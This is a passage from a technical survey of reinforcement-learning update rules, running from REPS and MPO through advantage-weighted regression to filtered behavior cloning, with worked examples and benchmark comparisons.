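| 5 | 0.406, 0.298, 0.296 | 0.029 | 2.19 | 2.54 |
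| 10 | 0.454, 0.301, 0.245 | 0.007 | 2.04 | 2.97 |

The function g reaches its minimum of 2.44 at a temperature of about 2.8, and this minimum equals the highest mean reward the limit permits. A temperature fixed at 1 would move the policy by 0.74 nats, more than seven times the limit.

Multiplying all the rewards by ten, as a change of units might, raises the computed temperature to about 28 and leaves the new policy the same as before. If the temperature is instead fixed at 1, A and B have a combined probability of about three in a billion, so in practice neither would be sampled again. C happens to be the best action here, but the policy would collapse onto it just as permanently if its reward of 40 were due to chance.

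For small limits, a simple approximation shows what the computed temperature depends on. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the old policy, then

β ≈ σ / √(2ε), and the mean reward rises by about σ √(2ε).

In the example, these formulas give a temperature of 2.54 and a gain of 0.51, while the exact values are 2.81 and 0.54. Only the spread of the rewards matters. Adding a constant to every reward slowed the refit with raw rewards, but here it changes neither the temperature nor the new policy.

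Over four updates with the same limit, the probability of C rises to 0.39, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.96, with temperatures of 2.81, 2.86, 2.38 and 1.39. Van Hoof and colleagues note that the temperature falls by itself as a policy converges, whereas some related methods need a schedule to lower it. The fifth update removes A and B, because shifting their remaining probability to C changes the policy by only 0.046 nats, which is within the limit. The limit applies to each update separately, so it slows the loss of alternatives but doesn't prevent it.

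The user still has to choose ε. Peters and colleagues warned that a very large value can destroy the policy and that a suitable one depends on the problem and the number of samples. But a limit in nats carries over between tasks with different reward scales. Macfarlane, Toledo and colleagues (2024) computed the temperature in the same way for a later method, *SPO*, and compared it with a range of fixed temperatures on simulated robots, Rubik's Cube and the puzzle game Sokoban. The computed temperature was among the best settings in every environment. A well-chosen fixed temperature could also work, which fits the later decision to keep β fixed in advantage-weighted regression, but finding one takes a separate search for each task.

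### When actions lead to new states

REPS also covers problems in which an action affects the states that follow. A new policy then changes how often each state occurs as well as what happens in it. REPS therefore limits the divergence between joint distributions of states and actions, and it requires the state frequencies to be consistent: in the long run, the policy has to enter each state as often as it leaves it. This requirement adds a multiplier V(s) for each state, and the solution becomes

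π(a|s) ∝ p(s, a) exp( δ(s, a)/β ), with δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where p(s, a) is the observed frequency of state s with action a, and s′ is the next state. The multiplier V plays the part of a value function, which estimates how good it is to be in a state. The quantity δ is positive when an action leads to more than its state's value predicts. REPS finds V and β together by minimizing the same dual function with δ in place of r.

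Subtracting V(s) accounts for differences in average reward between states, which are a problem for raw reward weights. Estimating E[V(s′)] is harder. The simplest approach uses the one next state that followed each action, but the exponential then gives more weight to actions that had lucky outcomes. Van Hoof and colleagues observe that this approach works well only in deterministic environments, and they replace it with a learned model of the transitions.

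### What REPS achieved

Peters and colleagues first compared REPS with two policy gradient methods on three small problems. One problem is a chain of five states with two actions. The first action always returns the learner to the start and gives a reward of 2. The second gives no reward until the learner reaches the last state, where it gives 10 and lets the learner stay. A learner that stops trying the second action too early keeps getting 2 forever. REPS did best on all three, averaged over 150 runs, even though the researchers had tuned the gradient methods for maximum performance. REPS also learned faster than SARSA, a standard method based on action values, on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill.

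The robot experiment was a simulation of table tennis. The robot had a large set of stored strokes, and REPS trained the network that chose among them for each incoming ball. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. When training started from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, the success rate could stall at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to about 59%.

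REPS still converged prematurely, although it was designed to prevent this. Limiting the size of each policy change controls how fast the policy moves away from its data, but it can't add good strokes that the data lack. The experiments also didn't compare REPS with the same exponential weights at a fixed temperature, so they don't isolate the benefit of computing the temperature.

In later work, Van Hoof and colleagues had a physical robot learn from camera images to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. They set ε to 0.8, and in five of six trials the robot learned a policy that swung the pendulum up and balanced it.

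When each trial is scored as a whole, the REPS update closely resembles those of two earlier methods, reward-weighted regression and PoWER, although the methods start from different objectives. Peters and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the relation was "not yet fully understood".

### MPO and the learned score

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues at DeepMind adapted this approach to deep neural networks in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018). In a task with continuous states, REPS usually has only one recorded action per state, so it can't directly compare alternatives in the same state. Their method, MPO, first trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected discounted return after action a in state s. The network can then score actions that the robot has never carried out.

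MPO trains the Q network on a store of past experience, much of it from earlier policies. It uses an existing method, Retrace, to correct for the difference between those policies and the current one. Reusing off-policy data saves many trials, but it makes the policy depend on the accuracy of the learned scores.

In the E-step, MPO takes a batch of states from the store and samples several actions for each from the current policy. The weight of action i in state j is

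wᵢⱼ = exp( Q(sⱼ, aᵢ)/β ) / Σₖ exp( Q(sⱼ, aₖ)/β ).

The temperature again comes from a dual function,

g(β) = βε + β · average over states of log( average over actions of exp( Q(s, a)/β ) ).

In practice, MPO updates β with gradient steps while it trains the networks. β rises when the weights are too unequal and falls when they are too close to equal.

The weights in each state sum to 1, so a state with high returns counts no more than one with low returns. MPO also exponentiates an estimate of the average return, so if the estimates are accurate, it ranks the earlier gamble between 0 and 4 below the sure 2.5 at every temperature.

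Abdolmaleki and colleagues proved that a variant of the procedure never lowers its objective, the return minus a penalty for divergence. The proof assumes exact Q values and small enough steps in the fit. When the Q values are learned and only a few actions are sampled, the proof is more a reason to use the procedure than a guarantee that the objective won't fall.

### A second limit on the fit

The M-step fits the policy network to the weighted actions by supervised learning. The E-step limit does not constrain this fit, because it applies only to the weights on the sampled actions. The network also assigns probabilities to actions outside the sample and to states outside the batch, and these can change much more. MPO therefore adds a second limit:

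maximize Σ wᵢⱼ log π_new(aᵢ|sⱼ), subject to average KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ ε′.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues derived this limit from a prior belief that the new parameters lie near the old ones. The method is named after maximum a posteriori estimation, the statistical term for fitting parameters with such a prior.

The three-action example shows why the second limit matters. If a batch happens to contain no C, an unrestricted refit removes C for good. The E-step limit cannot prevent this, since it compares only actions in the batch. The M-step limit can. For any set of actions with old probability a and new probability b, *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the bound

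KL(π_old‖π_new) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ).

As b approaches zero, the right-hand side grows without bound. With a = 0.2 and a limit of 0.1 nats, one bad batch can lower the probability of C no further than 0.065, and later batches can raise it again.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL(π_old‖π_new) and KL(π_new‖π_old) penalize different mistakes. A KL divergence is forward when the fixed distribution comes first and reverse when the distribution being adjusted comes first. In the E-step, REPS and MPO limit the reverse divergence. The weighted fit in the M-step minimizes a forward divergence, and MPO's second limit is also on a forward divergence.

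A reverse divergence stays small when a distribution drops alternatives. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* shows that a forward divergence has no upper limit in this case. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates the reverse divergence for a distribution made of separate peaks. If one peak is kept and the others are dropped, the divergence is −log of that peak's share of the probability. For two peaks that hold 70% and 30%, keeping only the larger gives a divergence of 0.36 nats. By the same formula, dropping an action with a probability of 0.05 gives 0.051 nats, which is within a limit of 0.1.

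With Gaussian policies, the difference shows in the spread. Suppose the old policy has a standard deviation of 1 and the new one has the same mean.

| New standard deviation | Reverse, KL(π_new‖π_old) | Forward, KL(π_old‖π_new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

A forward limit penalizes narrowing the policy more than widening it, and a reverse limit does the opposite. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore chose the forward direction for the M-step, which makes the policy's randomness less likely to collapse. The choice matters much less when a policy changes slightly, as the row for 0.9 shows.

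The direction also affects the form of the best policy. If the objective is the mean reward minus β times the forward divergence KL(p‖q), Lagrange multipliers give

q(y) = β p(y) / (λ − r(y)),

with no exponential. As *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes in a derivation for language models, λ has to exceed the largest reward. In the three-action example, a forward limit of 0.1 nats leads to probabilities of about 0.34, 0.26 and 0.40 and a mean reward of 2.47, close to the result with the reverse limit.

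*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports a language-model experiment in which a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's answers too random.

### Why a Gaussian policy still shrinks

A forward limit only slows the loss of spread. A second paper by Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), traced the problem to weighted likelihood itself. Each fit concentrates on the best actions in the current sample, even when much better ones lie outside it. If the spread shrinks faster than the mean approaches those better actions, the policy gets stuck.

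Suppose a Gaussian policy over one continuous action has mean 0 and variance 1, the score is −(a − 4)²/2, which is highest at a = 4, and the temperature is 1. The tilted policy is then a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 0.5, so an ordinary weighted fit halves the variance while moving the mean only halfway to the best action. Repeated updates would still bring the mean to 4 if the averages were exact, but with a few samples per update, the narrowing policy is less and less likely to sample actions near 4.

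The remedy is to fit the mean and the variance separately, each with the other held at its old value. In the example, the mean again moves to 2, but the variance around the old mean is 0.5 + 2² = 4.5. Before any limits apply, the policy therefore widens as it searches for better actions. Once the mean has reached 4, the squared shift in the mean disappears from the calculation and the variance shrinks.

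Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested both fits on two standard mathematical functions, so that errors in a learned Q network could not affect the results. Even with a KL limit, the ordinary fit narrowed the policy from the start and converged too early. The separate fits first widened the policy, then narrowed it after finding the optimum.

The original version of MPO had already set separate limits of 0.1 nats for the mean and 0.0001 nats for the covariance, which is the counterpart of the variance for actions with several components. For a single action component, the first limit lets the mean move by about 0.45 standard deviations in one update, while the second lets the standard deviation change by only about 1%.

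### Results on simulated bodies

The first MPO experiments used 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated bodies range from a pendulum to a humanoid. MPO used the same settings on every task and needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average to reach its best performance. The main comparison was with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that trains only on fresh data. PPO took about ten times as long on several tasks. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories to do at least as well as PPO did after about a million.

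Much of this advantage came from the Q network and the reuse of old data. A policy gradient method with the same kind of Q network also learned well, as long as its bonus for randomness was the right size. The right size differed between tasks, and using one size for all of them made learning unstable on some. The KL limits mainly removed the need to tune this bonus for each task.

The second paper gives more direct evidence for the limits. Without them, a humanoid learning to stand became unstable and ended with a much lower score. The best limit depended on the task. The tightest of three limits on the mean worked best on the standing task, but on a parkour task the tightest slowed learning and the loosest hurt the final result. The revised algorithm handled 31 tasks with the same settings. The return on one task reached about 4 million, far above the scale of the others. The method should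 be able to handle such differences because its temperature adapts to the rewards.

MPO also works when the actions are a fixed list of choices, but its first results with such actions were modest. The tests covered five Atari games and used the same KL limits as for the simulated bodies. MPO matched the best of three earlier methods on Pong and came close on Tennis, but scored less than half as much as the best on Breakout and Q*bert.

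### V-MPO and the better half of the batch

*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) made discrete actions a main application. V-MPO trains mostly on fresh data and replaces the Q network with a simpler one that estimates V(s), the expected return from a state. The advantage of an action is the reward observed over the next several steps, plus the estimated value of the state at the end, minus V(s). The policy loss is a weighted likelihood, with weights proportional to exp(advantage/β) and normalized over the whole batch. The M-step again has its own KL limit.

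Macfarlane and colleagues describe MPO and V-MPO as differing in breadth and depth. MPO compares several actions in each state but relies on the Q network to estimate their consequences. V-MPO follows the real consequences for several steps, but for only one action per state. Its weights therefore depend partly on chance in a single trajectory, and when the environment is random, the exponential again favors lucky outcomes.

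V-MPO also discards the half of the batch with the lowest advantages. Song and colleagues found that this improved learning substantially. If a batch in the three-action example contains five As, three Bs and two Cs, the value of the state is 1.9, and the advantages of A, B and C are −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. V-MPO therefore keeps only the Bs and Cs. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the computed temperature is 2.2, and the total weights are 0 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.62 for C.

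These weights are 0.79 nats from the old policy, although the limit is 0.1. V-MPO computes the temperature from the retained samples only, and discarding half of a batch always adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which the temperature calculation ignores. The M-step limit has to control the actual change. Because it is a forward limit, the policy cannot drop A entirely, even though A has no weight in the fit. (A later extension of MPO to preference data learns from the bad samples as well.)

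The experiments suggest that this second limit matters. In one task, a humanoid with 56 controllable joint movements had to run and jump over gaps, guided by camera images. V-MPO learned the task from scratch, but it learned poorly without the M-step limit. Song and colleagues also point out that earlier attempts to combine REPS with neural networks had performed very badly and often got stuck in local optima. REPS has no limit on the fit, but it also differs from V-MPO in other ways, including the choice of samples, so this comparison alone can't show which change made the difference.

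Song and colleagues trained V-MPO with 24 combinations of settings on a benchmark in which one network learns 57 Atari games at once. Every run beat the best run of IMPALA, a policy gradient method whose settings had been optimized during training. The network's median score passed the human level after about 4 billion frames. When trained on Breakout alone, V-MPO scored the maximum of 864 in every episode, compared with 360.5 for the original MPO.

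V-MPO reached higher final returns than MPO on a humanoid with 22 controllable joint movements, but MPO needed far less data. MPO is therefore better suited to physical robots, where each trial takes time and wears out the machine, and V-MPO to simulators that can supply billions of frames.

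## Advantage-weighted regression and the move to neural networks, 2019

MPO and V-MPO brought weighted regression to deep neural networks, but both need a second KL limit and an optimizer for the temperature, and MPO also needs a Q network. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simpler algorithm, AWR. It keeps the supervised fit and exponential weights of the 2007 method, but subtracts a learned baseline from the returns and trains on data from earlier policies as well as the latest one. AWR consists of two regressions and adds only a few lines of code to standard supervised learning.

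### A poor record with neural networks

By 2019, reward-weighted regression had done badly in two well-known comparisons. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits the average KL divergence of each update. The paper compared TRPO with reward-weighted regression and other methods on a pole-balancing task and three simulated robots that had to swim, hop or walk. TRPO found the best solutions to all four problems.

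Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) published more detailed results in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*. Reward-weighted regression balanced a pole on a cart about as well as TRPO, with an average return over training of 4,862 against TRPO's 4,870. On a two-legged walker it averaged only 136, while REINFORCE averaged 507 and TRPO 1,194. REPS did even worse on the walker, averaging −37. Reward-weighted regression typically improved fast at first and then slowed sharply. It was the only gradient-trained method in the benchmark that needed no tuning.

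Duan and colleagues made the weights nonnegative by subtracting the lowest return in each batch, rather than by using exponential weights. One very bad trajectory could therefore make all the other weights nearly equal. If the lowest return in a batch is −50, returns of 1, 2 and 4 receive weights of 51, 52 and 54. This slows learning, just as adding a large constant to every reward does, and it may have contributed to the poor results. But Peng and colleagues later tested the exponential version with neural networks, and it also did badly.

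### Two regressions and a replay buffer

In each round of AWR, the current policy acts for about 2,000 steps. The algorithm adds these steps to a replay buffer, which holds the most recent 50,000 and so contains data from about 25 successive policies. AWR then fits a value network V to the whole buffer by minimizing the average of

(R − V(s))²,

where R is the return that followed the action taken in state s. Finally, it fits the policy to the same buffer by maximizing the average of

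exp( (R − V(s))/β ) log π(a|s).

The difference R − V(s) is the advantage. AWR estimates the return R with TD(λ), a standard estimator that blends the observed rewards with the value network's predictions. The plain sum of discounted rewards would be noisier because it depends on everything that happens later in the trajectory.

The policy loss follows from almost the same constrained problem as in REPS. Peng and colleagues maximize the expected improvement over the policy μ that produced the data, rather than the expected return, and this brings the baseline into the formula. The solution is again a tilted policy,

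π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp( (R − V(s))/β ) / Z(s).

Gerhard Neumann and Jan Peters had already weighted actions by exponentiated advantages in 2009, in a method that used kernels instead of deep networks.

Here μ is the mixture of all the policies whose data are in the buffer, so old data need no importance weights, unlike in PoWER. But each refit is only meant to improve on the average of these past policies, so it can succeed and still produce a policy worse than the latest one.

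### What subtracting the baseline changes

In the example with three actions, adding 10 to every reward increased the number of updates the refit needed with raw rewards from 4 to 19. The average reward also rises by 10, so the advantages of A, B and C remain −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. The exponentials of these advantages are all positive, so they can serve as weights. The table shows one update with the added 10 and a temperature of 1. Two rows cap the weights at 20, as AWR does.

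| Weight | Weights of A, B, C | New probabilities | Mean reward, original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 11, 12, 14 | 0.462, 0.303, 0.235 | 2.01 |
| exp(reward) | 59874, 162755, 1202604 | 0.094, 0.153, 0.753 | 3.41 |
| exp(reward), capped at 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 1.90 |
| exp(advantage), capped at 20 | 0.41, 1.11, 8.17 | 0.094, 0.153, 0.753 | 3.41 |

With advantage weights, C passes 0.9 after two updates, with or without the added 10. In a single situation, the exponential alone would be enough to remove the constant, as the second row shows. But the weights in that row are so large that a cap makes them all equal, and the policy learns nothing. The baseline keeps the weights in a range where the cap rarely matters.

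The baseline matters more when one network has to handle many states. Suppose the network is also trained on a second state, in which the same actions earn 1, 2 and 4, without the added 10. If the weights are exp(reward), each example from the first state gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the corresponding example from the second, so the second has almost no effect on training. Subtracting each state's average reward makes the two sets of weights identical.

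AWR still gives some states more influence than others because its loss does not divide each weight by Z(s), the average weight in that state. An exact fit to the tilted policy would include this division, as MPO in effect does. The average weight is 1 in a state where all actions are equally good and 2.17 in the three-action example, so states where the choice of action matters more have more influence on the fit.

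### A constant temperature and a cap on the weights

AWR also replaces the computed temperature with a constant, setting β to 0.05 for every task, and caps each weight at 20. Peng and colleagues justify the constant as a further simplification that they found to work as well, though their experiments do not compare it with a computed temperature. They cap the weights because occasional huge ones could make gradients explode.

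At a temperature of 0.05, a weight reaches the cap when the advantage is 0.15, so actions with larger advantages get no additional weight. A constant temperature also makes the update depend on the scale of the rewards. With rewards ten times as large and a temperature of 1, the probabilities of A and B in the example fell to nearly zero. With the cap, B keeps a probability of 0.17, but A still falls to about 1 in 78,000. The cap thus prevents one extreme return from taking nearly all the probability from reasonable alternatives, but actions with large negative advantages can still become very unlikely.

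With β constant, AWR does not enforce a limit on the KL divergence, though the replay buffer partly restrains it. Each round replaces only about 4% of the buffer, so the mixture μ changes slowly, and the tilted policy that AWR fits cannot move far from it.

### Results on simulated robots

Peng and colleagues tested AWR on six standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments. The table gives the average final return over five runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy method that trains a Q network and uses that network's gradient to update the policy.

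| Task | RWR | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 121 | – | 229 |

AWR beat both PPO and reward-weighted regression on every task. It scored close to SAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and ahead of it on Hopper, but far behind on Humanoid, the most complex body. SAC also needed fewer samples to reach its results. SAC does not apply easily to LunarLander, which has discrete actions, because it needs the gradient of Q with respect to a continuous action.

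The paper lacks the most informative comparison, which would be with MPO. Peng and colleagues found no public code that matched MPO's published results and could not reproduce them. Their experiments therefore can't show how much the simplifications reduced performance.

Peng and colleagues also trained a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom and a dog with 82 to imitate motion-capture recordings. Reward-weighted regression could control a complex body, but not reliably. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored about 0.05 or less on the humanoid's cartwheel and spin kick. On the dog, it equaled AWR and PPO at trotting, with 0.86, and scored 0.78 at cantering, compared with 0.86 for AWR and 0.76 for PPO. Peng and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's acrobatics were harder than the dog's ordinary gaits.

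### Which changes mattered

Peng and colleagues removed parts of AWR one at a time to find out which mattered to its performance. The replay buffer and the baseline mattered most. Training only on the latest policy's data made learning unstable, possibly because the networks overfitted the small batch. Replacing TD(λ) with plain observed returns did less harm, and the algorithm remained competitive on some tasks.

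The run without a baseline used the weight exp(R/β). At a temperature of 0.05, this weight exceeds 20 for any return above 0.15. If the cap was still in place, that run may have come close to copying the actions in the buffer regardless of reward. The result shows that AWR needs a baseline at its chosen temperature and cap, but a run without one might have lost less performance at a better-suited temperature.

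Buffer size also had a large effect. Peng and colleagues tried capacities from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers could make training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower, even when nearly all the data came from old policies. This fits the buffer's role as an indirect limit on policy change. AWR users therefore balance speed and stability partly by choosing how much old data to keep, whereas REPS has them set a limit on policy change in nats.

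### Learning from a fixed dataset

AWR can also train on a fixed dataset, with no new trials. This setting, offline reinforcement learning, matters for robots because trials are slow and can cause damage. Peng and colleagues recorded a million steps on each of several Gym tasks, using a policy trained with SAC, then used each recording as AWR's replay buffer without changing the algorithm.

AWR matched or beat the policy that produced the data. It also performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two more complex methods designed for fixed datasets. SAC and the similar TD3 often did worse than plain behavior cloning. Their Q networks can greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and only new trials would correct the error. AWR avoids most of this problem because it trains the policy only on recorded actions. But the data came from already capable policies, which made imitation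 a strong starting point, so the test gives little evidence about learning from poor data.

### When each state has only one recorded action

Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, identified a weakness in the policy fit. With continuous states or camera images, a robot almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so the buffer contains one action per state. For a single recorded action a with weight w, the fit maximizes

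w log π(a|s).

The weighted log-likelihood, w log π(a|s), is highest at π(a|s) = 1 for any positive weight w, however small. A network flexible enough to treat each state separately would therefore copy every action in the buffer, good or bad. Kozakowski and colleagues proved this for discrete actions and for Gaussian policies.

They demonstrated the problem with a game called BitFlip. The state is a string of N bits and a step counter, and each action flips one bit. Turning a 0 into a 1 earns 1 point, and turning a 1 into a 0 loses 1 point. A game lasts five steps, so the best score is 5. AWR's performance began to fall at N = 8, where the game has 1,280 states. With 20 to 30 bits, it struggled to gain even one point.

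AWR nevertheless did well on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where states hardly ever repeat either. This may have been because its networks were small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and so had to treat similar states alike. Each round also made only about five passes over the buffer, which may have left the networks little time to memorize it. The weights then determine which of several actions from nearby states has more influence. In BitFlip, a network has to learn the relation between bits and actions from far less data, only 1,000 steps per round for ten rounds.

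Kozakowski and colleagues propose a remedy close to MPO's E-step. Their algorithm, QWR, samples several actions in each state from the policy that originally acted there, scores them with a learned Q network and fits the policy to all of them. QWR still performed well with 30 bits. After 100,000 steps on the simulated robots, it did about as well as SAC.

### Changing the scores: AWAC, CRR and IQL

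AWR exponentiates the return of a single trajectory, so it also gives extra weight to lucky outcomes. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of problem biases their estimate but found the estimate effective in practice. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) describes a choice between two actions in which AWR favors the wrong one at every temperature.

Two methods from 2020 replace the observed return with a learned Q function, as MPO does. *AWAC* (Nair and colleagues, 2020) trains Q by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate toward the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. It then weights the recorded actions by exp(advantage/β). Nair and colleagues wanted to start from a fixed dataset and continue with new trials. Some earlier offline methods had fitted a separate model of the policy that produced the data so they could stay close to it.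 AWAC needs no such model, and Nair and colleagues found that this made it less conservative when new data arrived.

*Critic Regularized Regression* introduced CRR, which has two main variants. According to *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022), the variant with exponential weights is equivalent to AWAC on a fixed dataset. The other gives a recorded action a weight of 1 if its Q value is higher than that of the policy's own action, and 0 otherwise, as in filtered behavior cloning. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) used this binary variant on data whose rewards came from a learned reward model.

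Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, keeps AWR's form of policy fit but changes how the value functions learn. An ordinary V is the average of Q over the recorded actions. IQL instead minimizes a squared error that counts more when Q is above V than when it is below:

|τ − 1(Q < V)| · (Q − V)².

Here 1(Q < V) is 1 if Q is less than V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, which is 1.90 in the three-action example. At τ = 0.9 it is 3.19, much closer to the best reward of 4. Within a single state, a higher V only scales all the weights down by the same factor. Its more important effect is to raise Q values in earlier states, because IQL trains those on the rewards plus the V of the next state. An early action can therefore have a high Q value because it leads to a state where some recorded action did well, even if most actions recorded there did badly. IQL learns these values without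 evaluating any action outside the data.

### Whether the regression wastes the value function

After learning a value function, these methods still have to turn it into a policy, a step called policy extraction. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared AWR's regression with DDPG+BC, which uses the gradient of Q to move the policy's action in the direction that raises Q and adds a behavior-cloning term to keep it near the data. The researchers gave both methods the same learned value functions and tuned each method for every setting. The full study took 15,488 training runs.

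DDPG+BC did as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. The gap was widest on data from exploratory policies, where few recorded actions were good. On a walking task with such data, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC 191. AWR did clearly better only on a robot manipulation task with camera images, where it scored 23 against 20. In a maze task, AWR's performance depended mainly on how much data was used to fit the policy, whatever the temperature, so a better value function helped little.

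Park and colleagues say the gap arises partly because weighted regression can only average recorded actions. This limit made the 2007 robot arm safer, but it also rules out actions slightly beyond the data, even when the value function correctly rates them higher. Exponential weights also waste data. One example with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 examples with a weight of e², and AWR with a low temperature severely overfitted a small dataset. Capping weights at 20 would reduce that ratio to 2.7, but would also ignore differences among the best actions. Because all the weights are positive, the fit can also raise the probability of every recorded action, the problem BitFlip exposed.

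They recommend that practitioners always use the gradient method instead. That advice suits problems with continuous actions and a value function accurate enough to follow beyond the data. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) describe a similar trade-off in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*. They group AWR with methods that make a single policy improvement over a dataset. These methods are simple and stable, but their final performance can be limited.

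*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the regression but changes the actions it fits. It first searches near each recorded action for one with a higher Q value, then fits the policy to these improved actions with exponential advantage weights. The policy can then choose actions better than any in the dataset. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR in its original role, to keep the policy within the range of the recorded actions. It estimates the advantage as the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, and notes that this credits the action for any luck in the transition.

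## Filtered behavior cloning and language-model self-training

AWR and its successors have to learn a value function before they can weight any action. Filtered behavior cloning needs only the returns. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the usual version: rank the recorded trajectories by return, keep the top k% and imitate them. The method is weighted regression with the weights

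w = 1 if R ≥ b, and w = 0 otherwise,

where R is the return of the whole trajectory and b is the threshold. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it in this form, as a cloning loss with a 0/1 weight.

When the threshold is a percentile, only the order of the returns matters. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all of them by ten leaves the kept set unchanged, which avoids the reward-scale problems of earlier methods. The percentage replaces the temperature in controlling how far the target distribution is from the data. If a fraction k of the data is kept, the target's KL divergence from the data is log(1/k) nats, or 2.3 nats for the top 10%.

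The filter also gives a trajectory that barely passes the same weight as the best one, and it weights every action within a trajectory equally. The policy therefore copies any mistakes in the trajectories that pass and learns nothing from good actions in those that are filtered out.

### The top 10% as a baseline for robots

*Decision Transformer* (2021) named the method percentile behavior cloning, or %BC, and used it to check whether a more elaborate model was just imitating the best part of its data. The tests used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded datasets for simulated robots, where a score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. Cloning all the data scored an average of 39.5 across eight datasets. Keeping only the top 40%, 25% and 10% raised the average to 49.4, 52.7 and 56.7. The main offline reinforcement learning method in the comparison, conservative Q-learning (CQL), trains a Q function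 to assign low values to actions missing from the data, and it scored 43.5.

Later experiments reversed that result. The table gives averages over the six datasets that three papers all used. For each of three simulated robots, one dataset comes from a mediocre policy and the other from the training history of such a policy.

| Paper | Cloning all data | Cloning the top 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
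| *Decision Transformer* | 42.2 | 61.6 | 50.5 |
| *RvS* | 41.9 | 58.9 | 71.3 |
| *CORL* | 41.1 | 52.3 | 66.7 |

The papers report closely matching scores for plain cloning but not for CQL. The first paper copied its CQL scores from the original CQL publication. *RvS* (2021) and *CORL* (2022) ran the algorithm themselves and got much better results, although *CORL* had to tune it heavily. Much of the filter's early advantage over CQL therefore came from the low CQL scores used in the first comparison.

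How much filtering helps depends on the data. In *CORL*, a one-legged hopping robot scored 52 when it cloned a mixture of mediocre and expert data, and 111 when it cloned only the top 10%. When all the data came from one mediocre policy, filtering barely changed HalfCheetah's score, since the best trajectories were little better than the rest. In *RvS*, plain and filtered cloning both scored below 3 on data from random policies, which contained nothing good to imitate, while CQL reached 10.

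Filtering also discards data that the policy may need. *Decision Transformer* includes a test on four Atari games with only 1% of the usual data. Cloning all of this data scored 139 on Breakout and 85 on Pong, while cloning only the top 10% scored 29 and 2.5. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. For policies conditioned on a desired return, it found that smooth weights, which favor good trajectories but keep some of the others, gave better and more stable results than a hard 10% filter.

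Filtering is also weak when the best behavior has to combine parts of several trajectories. In the AntMaze tasks, a legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. One trajectory may cover the first half of the route well and another the second half. A value function can connect the two, but a filter can only accept or reject each trajectory as a whole. In *CORL*, the top-10% filter averaged 20 on these tasks and IQL 57. *RvS* instead kept every successful trajectory and averaged 41, with 28 and 34 in the two largest mazes, about twice CQL's published scores there. When returns are only 0 or 1, a fixed percentage is a poor choice because it includes failures if too few trajectories succeed and discards successes if many do.

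Over all the *CORL* tasks, the filter averaged 43, compared with 62 for both AWAC and IQL, which use exponential advantage weights. Judging individual actions with a learned value function therefore helped considerably on robot data. The filter's results are also flattering. *Decision Transformer* points out that the best percentage can be found only by running each policy in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

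The filter did best when the reward came only at the end. In a small grid world, the learner has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in a third. Cloning only the successful trajectories from 10,000 made up of random actions produced a policy that succeeded 95% of the time. CQL, which has to pass the value of opening the door back through many steps, succeeded 13% of the time. Training a language model on math problems resembles this task because the model writes a long answer, a checker scores it once, and more answers are easy to generate.

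### A correctness filter is the 1997 update

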